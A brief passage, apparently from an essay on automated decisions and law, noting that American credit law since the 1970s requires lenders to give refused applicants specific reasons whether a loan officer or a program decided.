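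Lawmakers can still settle some of these questions directly. Since the 1970s, American credit law has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and this requirement applies whether a loan officer or a program made the decision.
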